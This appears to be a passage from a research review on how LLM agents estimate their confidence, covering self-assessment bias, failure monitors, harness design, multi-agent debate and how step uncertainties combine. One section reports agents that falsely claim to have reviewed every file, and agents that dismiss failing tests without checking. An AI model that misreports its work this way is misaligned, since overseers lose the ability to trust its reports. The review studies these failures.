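The most obvious difference between the two studies is that the December agents assessed their own work in the conversation where they were doing it, while the February assessors read the work from outside. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by having models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate them for correctness. When a patch was presented in a new conversation as the user's, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, and 0.92 when it rated the patch in the next reply. Compared with the new conversation, ratings in the original one were higher mainly for broken patches.

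In a related test on insecure code, the bias appeared when a patch was part of the model's own earlier output. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch had much less effect, usually changing its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about security risks did not consistently reduce the bias, which fits the December finding that reasoning models forecast no better.

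A test by Kaddour and colleagues on 25 tasks also suggests that authorship alone has little effect. GPT gave its own patches an average estimate of 0.74 and Gemini's 0.51, which Kaddour and colleagues interpret as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 0.91 compared with 0.72 for its own, perhaps because GPT's patches were better. Averaged over the two judges, the models rated their own patches only 0.02 higher than the other model's.

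So where the question appears in the conversation could explain why agents rate their own ongoing work highly, but not why an outside assessor would lower its estimates as a run goes on. The February prompt may have contributed to that decline, since it included an instruction to look for signs of confusion, and a longer record can contain more of them. The size of the effect of the question's position is also uncertain, because Khullar and colleagues tested single patches rather than long runs, and their AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 of the ordinary reviews on SWE-bench Pro.

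The choice of model is a less convincing explanation, though it can't be ruled out because the two studies had no model in common. The Claude family had the sharpest contrast, with Sonnet models gaining confidence in their own runs and Opus 4.5 losing the most confidence as an outside assessor. A general tendency of Claude models towards optimism or doubt would not produce both results.

Task difficulty probably matters, because harder work gives an assessor more reasons for doubt. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) lists 14 changed lines per task for SWE-bench Verified, compared with 107 in the February study. GPT-4o fits this explanation, because it was the weakest of the December models and the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially.

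The timing differed too. The December forecasts were timed by the number of tool calls and included the final messages of agents that had already finished. The February forecasts stopped at 75% of the run, when the patch might still be incomplete, and an assessor may treat unfinished work as failed. Claude's rise from 0.17 to 0.61 after the patch was finished supports this explanation. Timing forecasts by percentage is also impractical because nobody can know that a run is 75% complete until it ends.

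The most likely explanation is that agents judge their own work generously while they are doing it and outsiders judge hard, unfinished work harshly. A direct test would copy a run at one step and put the same question about it to the agent and to a new assessor. *Last Step Matters* (2026) comes close, since it compares confidence written during the run with confidence from a separate call. However, its main prompt is about whether the current step will produce useful information rather than whether the task will succeed.

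### Whether early doubt is useful for stopping a run

If falling confidence identified runs that would fail, a system could save money by stopping them early. Srinivasan and colleagues trained several kinds of monitor to identify such runs, including a small language model that read the record of the run. They checked the monitors after 20,000 tokens, when about 88% of the runs in their main collection had already executed a test and a third had edited code. The monitors could partly tell easy issues from hard ones, but when the small language model compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue, its AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

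This suggests that poor prompting wasn't the only reason the February assessors' doubts were uninformative. The record at that stage may contain little that distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. But these results came from trained monitors rather than stated forecasts, and a stronger model might detect more.

In 216 of 224 configurations with a fixed token budget, letting the agent continue solved more issues at a lower average cost than stopping and restarting it based on the monitors' scores. The search agents of Ou and colleagues, described in the previous section, did gain from restarting, but they restarted only after completing an answer and giving it low confidence. A coding agent stopped halfway loses what it has learned about the repository.

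### Tests on newer models

Several studies from the second half of 2026 look at related questions with newer models, but none repeats the February experiment. The closest is a preliminary test in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study mainly about whether agents can manage their working time. The test uses ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. The agent then estimates its score from 0 to 100, and hidden tests determine the actual score. The agent is therefore forecasting how much of the program works, not the probability of complete success.

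Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 percentage points, and their estimates had little relation to the real scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and sometimes gave a score in the mid-90s to work that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

The switch from overrating in Opus 4.8 to underrating in Opus 5 may reflect a change in the quality of the work more than a change in self-assessment. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average, which puts its average estimate at about 85. Opus 5 passed about 97%, and it gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. A model that always answered 85 would also switch from overrating to underrating itself as its work improved. On one especially hard program, the source code of the PHP language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both detected that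 their work had gone badly, but they still estimated about 70 when the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

Models reviewing finished code are similarly poor at telling correct implementations from incorrect ones. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request, so judging the difficulty of the request did not help. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time.

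The companies' models erred in opposite directions. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Let $a$ be the share of correct code that a reviewer accepts and $r$ the share of wrong code that it rejects. For a simple yes or no, the AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{a+r}{2}.$$

The best reviewer's figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.575, close to those of the February assessors. A stricter reviewer is therefore not necessarily better at telling successes from failures. The bug-finding prompt likewise made GPT-5.2-Codex more doubtful without improving how well it ranked successes above failures.

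Agents' confidence may be misplaced partly because they rely on tests they wrote themselves. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend a software feature in several stages and compared the agents' own tests with hidden ones. About 74% of stages ended with the agent's last test passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did. In 94.9% of cases where a stage had failed, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

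Failing tests didn't make the agents much more careful. The agents dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test. They had checked this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

An agent's closing report can also hide the fact that it skipped work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models on tasks that required reviewing every file in a set. They left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. An assessor that relies on the closing report would repeat the error, but a harness could check which files the agent had opened.

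## The first half of 2026: How the harness changes an agent's confidence

The same model can give very different confidence estimates under different instructions. Kaddour and colleagues lowered their models' forecasts just by telling the reviewer to look for bugs. A harness, the program around the model, controls the instructions, how much of its earlier work the model sees, and what happens when confidence is low. To measure the harness's effect, researchers have to change only the harness and keep the model and tasks fixed.

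Four studies from the first half of 2026 come close to testing how the harness changes an agent's confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared a ReAct agent against several harnesses that add reflection. Matsnev (2026) compared three ways of eliciting confidence from a ReAct agent. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) and *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with and without communication between them.

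None of the four compares the confidence of a ReAct agent with that of a plan-then-execute agent, which writes a plan before it acts. Zhang and colleagues added their method to a research system with a separate planner, but they scored the quality of its reports, not its confidence.

### Keeping the agent's doubts in memory

A ReAct agent may be unsure of a guess at one step and treat it as a fact at the next, because the history records the action but not the doubt. The harness that Zhang and colleagues designed keeps the doubt in view:

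1. At each step, the model proposes an action, gives a confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, set between 0.8 and 0.95, the harness carries out the action.
3. If not, the harness returns the explanation to the model and asks it to address the doubts. It collects three new proposals, each of which the model can revise up to three times.
4. The harness scores each distinct action $a$ by the confidence behind it and picks the highest:

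$$S(a)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\hat c_k\,\mathbf 1\{a_k=a\}.$$

5. If the score is still below the threshold and the model has seen only the last few steps, the harness shows it the full history and repeats the reflection.
6. The harness stores the chosen action with its confidence and explanation, so the model can read them at later steps.

Suppose two of the three proposals are to open the fridge, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the third is to open a drawer, with a confidence of 0.9. Opening the fridge scores 0.5 and opening the drawer scores 0.3, so the fridge is chosen.

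The researchers tested the harness on 140 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 140 from WebShop, a simulated shop in which the agent must buy a product that fits a description. They also tested its two parts separately, using a memory-only version that stores the doubts but never reflects and a reflection-only version that doesn't store them. The ECE and AUROC below use the confidence at the last step. The paper's tables don't name the model that produced these figures.

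| Harness | ALFWorld: success | ECE | AUROC | WebShop: success | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 0.306 | 0.913 | 29.3% | 0.335 | 0.863 |
| Self-check at every step | 66.4% | 0.264 | 0.922 | 33.4% | 0.310 | 0.855 |
| Majority of six samples per step | 69.5% | 0.185 | 0.948 | 37.1% | 0.225 | 0.861 |
| Memory only | 65.7% | 0.109 | 0.963 | 31.4% | 0.185 | 0.865 |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.205 | 0.958 | 38.6% | 0.209 | 0.874 |
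| Memory and reflection | 74.3% | 0.174 | 0.968 | 42.9% | 0.188 | 0.888 |

Both parts reduced the ECE, but apparently for different reasons. If the agents were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence equals the success rate plus the ECE. On ALFWorld, this gives 0.94 for ReAct, 0.77 with memory only and 0.92 with the full harness. On WebShop, it gives 0.63, 0.50 and 0.62. Memory alone made the agent less confident while its success rate hardly changed. The full harness barely changed the agent's confidence but helped it complete more tasks, which brought its success rate closer to its confidence.

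That improvement in performance looks real. On ALFWorld, the full harness completed 20 tasks that ReAct failed and failed 5 that ReAct completed. Those 20 tasks are about 39% of ReAct's failures. The paper mistakenly gives this figure as 14.3%, which is their share of all 140 tasks.

Reflection is less useful as a check on confidence because it nearly always raises confidence. Depending on the threshold and the length of the history, confidence rose in 91.5% to 99.5% of reflections. It often rose more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation": the model writes a plausible but wrong justification, and its confidence might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Reflection can also lead the agent to abandon a correct action. In one run, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its reflection raised the possibility that the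 pen was a pencil, so it went to look in a drawer and ran out of steps.

A fall in the agent's uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that a harness works. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues had three models retry uncertain steps while repairing software. The retries reduced mean uncertainty by 6% to 20% and raised the share of issues solved at the first attempt by up to 15.6 percentage points, but runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long. The higher success rate is a better reason to use the method than the lower uncertainty.

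### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

Reflection can't supply a detail that the user left out, so Matsnev's harness uses a separate number for doubt about the request and asks the user for clarification when that number reaches 0.5. He compared this harness with the memory-only harness from January and with a ReAct agent that gives a single confidence estimate, which is then discarded. All three agents could ask for clarification.

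The tests used 100 tasks for each combination of model and harness. Half of the requests in the modified ALFWorld tasks left out an object or a place, as in "put a mug somewhere", and half of those in the modified WebShop tasks left out details such as the colour. When the agent asked about an incomplete request, the simulated user gave the full version.

The 73% improvement mentioned earlier is the rise in mean F1 on ALFWorld from 0.39 with ReAct to 0.68 with the separate number. The memory-only harness scored 0.50. On WebShop, the mean rose from 0.18 to 0.46. The separate number gave the highest F1 for all five models on WebShop and for four of them on ALFWorld. The exception, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, scored 0.77 with ReAct and 0.72 with the separate number.

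These scores are less impressive than they look. When half of the requests are incomplete, an agent that asks every time has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, almost the same as the 0.68 on ALFWorld. Accuracy is a fairer measure here because it also counts the times the agent is right not to ask. The new harness raised mean accuracy from 58% to 68% on ALFWorld and from 32% to 49% on WebShop, where random guessing would get 50%.

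At 32% accuracy, the ReAct agents often asked about the wrong requests. The memory-only harness had the same problem. Its precision and recall with DeepSeek on WebShop imply that it asked about roughly 43 of the 50 complete requests and only 9 of the 50 incomplete ones. This is possibly because a detailed description is harder to match, so the agent has trouble finding a product and concludes that the request is incomplete. With the separate number, the same model asked about 29 of the complete requests and 35 of the incomplete ones, which is better but still a weak signal.

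In other settings, agents ask too little. *Clarify Before Executing*, a July 2026 paper on software tools for 3D work, found that a ReAct agent often went ahead without asking the user, even though its harness gave it a command for asking.

Better questions also didn't lead to more completed tasks. Compared with ReAct, the new harness lowered mean success on the modified ALFWorld tasks from 41% to 37% and left it at about 10% on WebShop. Across all five test sets, including three without missing details, success was 28.6% with ReAct, 27.8% with memory and 27.0% with the separate number. Matsnev attributes the decline to "capability dilution", meaning that the model uses some of its reasoning to judge whether the request is clear and has less left for the task. Differences this small could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the largest fall he reports for GPT-5.1, from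 32.1% to 19.2% on REAL, a set of simulated websites.

Agents remained overconfident in all three harnesses. For GPT-5.1, the ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across harnesses and test sets. On the standard WebShop tasks, the ReAct agent had an ECE of 0.484 but an AUROC of 0.861, so its confidence could help someone choose which runs to check first but would need recalibration before being used as a probability.

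### Fitting a predictor to the run

A researcher can also leave the harness alone and estimate the agent's confidence from outside. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It turns the token probabilities from a finished run into 48 features, which describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what the first and last steps look like, and how long the run is. A logistic model combines the features $\mathbf x$ into a probability of success:

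$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w^\top\mathbf x+b)}}.$$

The researchers fit the weights $\mathbf w$ and the constant $b$ to runs with known outcomes. One version of the model drops features that add little, which helps when only a few hundred runs are available.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this version had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.454 and 0.593 for stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The Brier score there was 0.090, the same as a constant forecast of 10% would get for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. Most of that improvement came from correcting the overall level of confidence, which the predictor learned from labelled runs, while stated confidence used none.

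To test transfer, the researchers fitted the predictor on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another. The table compares the transferred predictor with one fitted on the target benchmark.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE: fitted on target | ECE: transferred | AUROC: fitted on target | AUROC: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
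| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA (assistant tasks) | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.686 | 0.647 |

The predictor transferred well between the two sets of factual questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, its ranking ability carried over completely but its confidence was far too high, much like the predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia and tested on arithmetic. A modest number of labelled runs could probably correct this overconfidence. On GPQA, the transferred predictor also lost much of its ranking ability. A predictor fitted on seven pooled benchmarks had the lowest ECE on GAIA, but the one fitted on GAIA itself ranked runs better and had a lower Brier score (0.233 compared with 0.245).

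There is less evidence about transfer between harnesses. Most of the runs came from smolagents, a harness in which the model acts by writing Python code. The method also improved GPT-4.1's confidence estimates on GPQA in a second harness, OAgents. The method can therefore work in either harness, but testing transfer would require fitting the weights in one and applying them unchanged in the other.

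A change of harness may well cause problems for the method, because features of the first and last steps were most often the strongest predictors, and the harness determines what those steps contain. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, a September 2026 paper that uses the method as a baseline, leaves out a final step that only submits the work, because that step's token probabilities mainly reflect that the run is ending. A predictor trained on final steps that contain an answer could misjudge runs that end this way, and a change from text actions to native tool calls might cause similar problems.

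### Agreement without independent evidence

Some harnesses give the same question to several agents and treat the share that agree as a confidence estimate. This works best when the agents make their mistakes independently. Lin and colleagues give a rule for combining independent votes on whether an answer is correct. It amounts to multiplying the odds that the answer is correct by one factor for each of the $m$ votes:

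$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times L_1\times L_2\times\cdots\times L_m.$$

Here $L_j$ is how many times likelier vote $j$ is when the answer is correct than when it is wrong.

Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question, each is right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they answer independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are $(0.7/0.3)^3\approx12.7$, or a probability of about 93%. If two of them copied the third, all three still agree, but the probability that they are right is only 70%.

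Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how debate affects agreement and accuracy. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy saw the answers, reasoning and stated confidence of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each copy saw only its own earlier answer. The tests were GSM-Hard (school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers) and MMLU-Hard (difficult exam questions). Each cell gives the average share of copies that gave the most common answer, then the accuracy of the group's answer.

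| Model and test | Self-correction | Gap | Debate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 73.0% / 61.0% | 12.0 | 83.5% / 58.8% | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 46.5% / 41.0% | 5.5 | 67.6% / 39.3% | 28.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 55.2% / 48.3% | 6.9 | 42.3% / 20.7% | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 81.7% / 66.7% | 15.0 | 90.1% / 60.7% | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 64.0% / 47.7% | 16.3 | 79.6% / 45.0% | 34.6 |
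| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 84.1% / 65.3% | 18.8 | 83.5% / 62.0% | 21.5 |

Anyone who used agreement as confidence would have been more overconfident after debate in all six cases. For Qwen and Llama, agreement rose while accuracy fell or stayed about the same. Ministral's agreement fell after debate on GSM-Hard, but its accuracy fell more.

The harness may have made conformity worse by listing the other copies' answers in order of stated confidence, because the agents tended to favour the first one. Seeing two other answers had nearly as much effect as seeing nine. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time when they saw two and 73.4% when they saw nine. In a later experiment, groups of three that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer on 73% to 83% of questions, including when it was wrong (*Who Convinced Whom?*,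 2026).

Communication doesn't always harm calibration, though. Huang and colleagues tested mixed panels of Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen models on five benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, the vote share had an ECE of 18.0% when the agents worked alone, 14.6% when they debated, and 19.5% when they answered in a chain, with later agents seeing earlier answers.

Debate probably helped because panels that don't communicate can be underconfident. On mathematics problems, agents that make mistakes tend to give different wrong answers, so an answer with only half the votes may be very likely to be right. By increasing agreement, debate then brings the vote share closer to the accuracy. On TruthfulQA, where many agents fall for the same misconception, the vote share was already too high.

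The chain did the most damage there. Of the agents that answered TruthfulQA questions correctly on their own, 31.7% gave a wrong answer in the chain. Average accuracy hardly changed, because about as many agents switched from wrong to right. But the agents' errors had become more alike, a problem that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Even agents that never communicate make correlated errors. In Huang and colleagues' regression, the baseline correlation between two agents' errors was 0.35 without communication, and communicating in a chain added 0.18. By a standard formula for averages of correlated values, ten agents that don't communicate carry about as much information as 2.4 independent ones, and ten agents in a chain carry about as much as 1.7.

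### Better confidence or only lower confidence

Debate mostly shifts the level of confidence, since it increases agreement, and whether that helps depends on the task. There is stronger evidence that the January memory harness improves the estimates themselves, because its AUROC rose on ALFWorld. Matsnev tested that harness again with GPT-5.1, so the two studies can be compared.

| Test | ECE: ReAct | ECE: memory | AUROC: ReAct | AUROC: memory |
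|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, January study | 0.335 | 0.185 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.484 | 0.256 | 0.861 | 0.811 |
| REAL, GPT-5.1 | 0.521 | 0.520 | 0.424 | 0.705 |

On WebShop, memory reduced the ECE in both studies without improving the ranking. Recalibrating the plain ReAct agent might have reduced it as much without changing the harness, but neither study includes that comparison.

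On ALFWorld, the AUROC rose in both studies, from 0.913 to 0.963 in January and from 0.849 to 0.949 with GPT-5.1. Recalibration that preserves order could not have raised it. But ALFWorld is an easy test of ranking because failed runs usually last longer. In Matsnev's runs, a score based only on the number of steps had an AUROC of 0.957 for the ReAct agent and 0.976 for the memory harness, both higher than that of stated confidence. The memory harness's estimates put runs in nearly the right order, but as probabilities they were no more accurate than a constant forecast equal to its success rate, which would have had a Brier score of 0.216 compared with their 0.217.

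REAL offers the best evidence of a real improvement, because the number of steps is of little use there and the AUROC still rose from 0.424 to 0.705. However, this result comes from one model on 100 tasks and depends on using the confidence at the last step. With a geometric mean of the confidence over all steps, the AUROC fell from 0.503 to 0.455.

These harnesses seem to change an agent's level of confidence more reliably than they improve how well that confidence ranks successful runs above failed ones. A fairer test would recalibrate a ReAct agent on one set of runs and compare it with the memory harness on another, using tasks in which long runs are no more likely to fail than short ones.

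## February to September 2026: Why reliable step scores do not give a reliable score for the whole run

When an agent gives a confidence at every step, its user still has to combine these into one estimate for the whole run. On REAL, the method used to combine them determined whether the memory harness's confidence ranked runs better or worse than chance. Multiplying the step confidences can give a badly wrong estimate even when each one is perfectly calibrated. Multiplication is the obvious method when every step must succeed, but it treats the steps as independent. Earlier researchers avoided multiplying and built scores that rank runs without giving a probability of success.

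### Weighting the steps

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give an example of a run whose last step looks fine. A woman asks an agent whether she can use security camera footage of a neighbour entering her garage as evidence in court. The agent finds a definition of surveillance that mentions crime prevention and concludes that she can, without checking privacy law or the rules of evidence. A score for the final answer alone could easily miss this omission.

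SAUP combines all the steps of a ReAct run:

1. It computes an uncertainty $U_i$ for each step from the average log-probability of the tokens in the thought and the action.
2. It measures how far the run so far has moved from the question, and how far each observation is from the thought and action that produced it. A small language model trained on reading comprehension supplies both distances.
3. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a series of measurements, uses the distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, has strayed moderately or has strayed far. This gives the step a weight $W_i$.
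4. The score for a run of $N$ steps is the root mean square of the weighted uncertainties:

$$U_{\text{run}}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}.$$

Because of the squaring, a few very uncertain steps can dominate the score for the whole run. The table gives the AUROC for some of the tests, which used HotpotQA and StrategyQA. StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that require several facts.

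| Score | HotpotQA, Llama 3 70B | HotpotQA, GPT-4o | StrategyQA, Llama 3 70B | StrategyQA, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-step score | 0.669 | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.710 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.728 | 0.782 | 0.629 | 0.723 |
| Weights from the distances alone | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| Weights from the hidden Markov model | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.809 |

Nearly all the improvement on StrategyQA came from the weights, but on HotpotQA they helped Llama a little and GPT-4o not at all. The hidden Markov model also needs people to label steps, and on StrategyQA the raw distances did about as well without labels. That test had only 229 questions, so small differences between the last two rows mean little.

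### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, replaced the weights with a quantity from information theory. For the decision $y_t$ at step $t$ of a task $x$, they split the entropy into two parts:

$$H(y_t\mid x)=H(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},x)+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}I(y_t;y_i\mid y_{i+1:t-1},x).$$

The first part is the model's uncertainty once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is the uncertainty that comes from how those decisions could have gone differently. In the High Plains run, an agent that has chosen the American region has little uncertainty about its next search. But it could have chosen another region and searched for something else, and a score for the current step alone omits this second part.

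Computing the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every alternative at every step. Five steps with ten alternatives each would take 100,000 runs. UProp instead samples several decisions at each step, continues with one, and estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the samples at earlier steps differed from the decisions it continued with.

With this shortcut, the estimate depends only on how varied the earlier samples were. It doesn't reflect whether the choice among them affected the next decision, which the formula is meant to capture. An agent that is unsure whether to open the fridge or the cupboard first gets the same inherited uncertainty when the order matters as when it has to open both anyway.

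Adding the two parts over a whole run also counts some uncertainty twice. Suppose an agent picks one of two pages at random and then follows the only link on that page. The random choice gives the run one bit of entropy. Before a correction for length, UProp's sum is two bits, one for each decision. This may be a sensible way to penalize early doubt, but the total is not the entropy of the run, although the paper describes it that way.

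Duan and colleagues report AUROC gains of 2.3% to 11% over scores designed for single answers. They tested models such as GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek-V3 on operating-system tasks and questions that require several facts. They assume that the same decisions always lead to the same observations, which rules out unreliable tools.

*Tools in the Loop* (Lymperopoulos and Sarathy, 2025) accounts for a tool's uncertainty by adding the tool's entropy to that of the final answer. In one test, a model used a classifier to identify flowers. If the classifier is split between two species, the whole system should be uncertain, even if the model repeats the classifier's answer with high confidence. For Llama 3 8B, including the classifier's entropy raised the AUROC from 0.615 to 0.845 on 150 questions. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the tool retrieved documents. The method also requires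 a tool that outputs its own probabilities, which a booking database normally does not.

### Uncertainty from the request, the agent and the environment

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, brought these sources together in February 2026. They describe a run as a series of actions $A_i$ and observations $O_i$. The environment state $E_i$ includes the conversation so far, which the agent can read, and the database, which it can see only through its tools. If $U$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a run with $T$ turns is

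$$U_{\text{run}}=U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\big].$$

The first term covers the task and the user's request, since someone who asks for "a flight to New York next week" could want many different bookings. The terms in the sum cover what the agent will do and what the user or tool will return. Most older methods keep only some of these terms. For example, a score for a single answer keeps one action term, and SAUP combines the action terms with weights.

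Oh and colleagues want this total to be lower on average for successful runs than for failed ones, but it might not be, even if calculated exactly. Entropy is high when an agent has five equally good next actions, though it may be in no danger of failing, and zero when the agent is set on one wrong action. Asking the user an open question may prevent a failure, but it also adds to the total because the reply is hard to predict. Asking lowers the total only if it reduces later terms by more than it added.

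They identify four practical difficulties, the first of which is choosing an estimator. Besides the limits on access and cost described earlier, stated confidence lacks a theoretical basis and tends to rise as the conversation gets longer. They tested two token-based scores and stated confidence on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC.

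| Model and domain | Success rate | Token log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

No score ranked runs well, and only GPT-4.1's telecom scores had a statistically significant correlation with success. Kimi failed so few telecom tasks that its AUROC values there are very imprecise. All the scores were averages over the agent's own output and left out the request and environment terms, so the test can't show whether the full formula would do better.

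Those environment terms are the second difficulty. An agent's model can assign probabilities to a customer's messages, but the customer does not write the way the model does. The researchers compared the agent model's probabilities for those messages with those from the model that wrote them, and the two distributions differed markedly.

The third difficulty is that an agent can reduce its uncertainty by asking questions or looking things up, while most methods only carry uncertainty forward from one step to the next. On τ²-bench, the average uncertainty of actions barely differed between successful and failed runs as they progressed. In the telecom tasks, it even fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

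Lastly, there is little data for developing better methods. Only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed evaluate every turn.

### Two steps and one coin

None of these scores is a probability of success. The product of the step confidences looks like one but can be too high or too low, as Lin and colleagues proved with a two-step example in September 2026.

Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 if the first and second steps succeed and 0 if they fail. Assume that the agent cannot repair a failed step, so the run succeeds only if both steps do, and its outcome is $Y=Y_1Y_2$. Each step succeeds half the time and the agent gives each a confidence of 0.5, so both confidences are perfectly calibrated. Their product is 0.25.

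Now suppose that a single coin toss decides both steps. If both succeed on heads and fail on tails, the run succeeds half the time. This could happen if both steps need the same database and it is available half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the run never succeeds. This could happen if a file arrives in one of two formats and each step's tool can read only one format, a different one for each step. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those confidences can be right in both.

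The missing information is the correlation $\rho$ between the two outcomes. If the steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\Pr(Y_1=1,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the example, this is $0.25+0.25\rho$, which equals 0.5 when the correlation $\rho$ is 1, 0 when it is −1, and the plain product, 0.25, only when it is 0.

Multiplication is valid with a different set of probabilities. For a run of $T$ steps, let $q_t$ be the probability that step $t$ succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Then

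$$\Pr(Y=1)=q_1q_2\cdots q_T$$

holds exactly, whatever the dependence between steps. In the first version of the coin example, a successful first step guarantees that the second succeeds, so the product is 0.5 × 1. In the second version, it is 0.5 × 0. But an agent asked how likely its next action is to work isn't necessarily giving this conditional probability, and it often doesn't know whether its earlier steps succeeded.

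A step could instead count as successful only if the run can still succeed afterwards. Under this definition, the first step in the opposite-sides example always fails, because the run will fail either way, and a confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. The proof therefore depends on judging each step by its own local goal. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that while the agent is working, nobody can observe whether the run can still succeed. Estimating this is close to the original problem.

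### Twenty steps on ALFWorld

To measure how much dependence matters in practice, Lin and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B 512 times on 134 of ALFWorld's household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. ALFWorld includes a planner that can work out the remaining steps from any position, so the researchers labelled a step correct if it did not make the remaining plan longer.

Over 20 steps, multiplying the observed step success rates gave 0.490, but the share of runs in which every step so far was correct was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. The calculation did not use agent confidence, so the gap comes entirely from dependence between steps.

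A run that has gone well so far is more likely than average to continue going well, and the product ignores this. The effect grows with the length of the run. Let $p_k$ be the success rate of step $k$ over all runs, $R_{k-1}$ the share of runs with no error before that step, and $\rho_k$ the correlation between success at step $k$ and an error-free record. Then

$$q_k=p_k+\rho_k\sqrt{\frac{(1-R_{k-1})\,p_k(1-p_k)}{R_{k-1}}}.$$

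In one example, a step has a success rate of 0.90, and success at that step has a correlation of 0.1 with having made no earlier errors. If 90% of runs reach the step without errors, those runs have a 0.91 chance of completing it. If only 10% do, their chance is 0.99. The same correlation can therefore have a much larger effect late in a run, when fewer runs are still free of errors.

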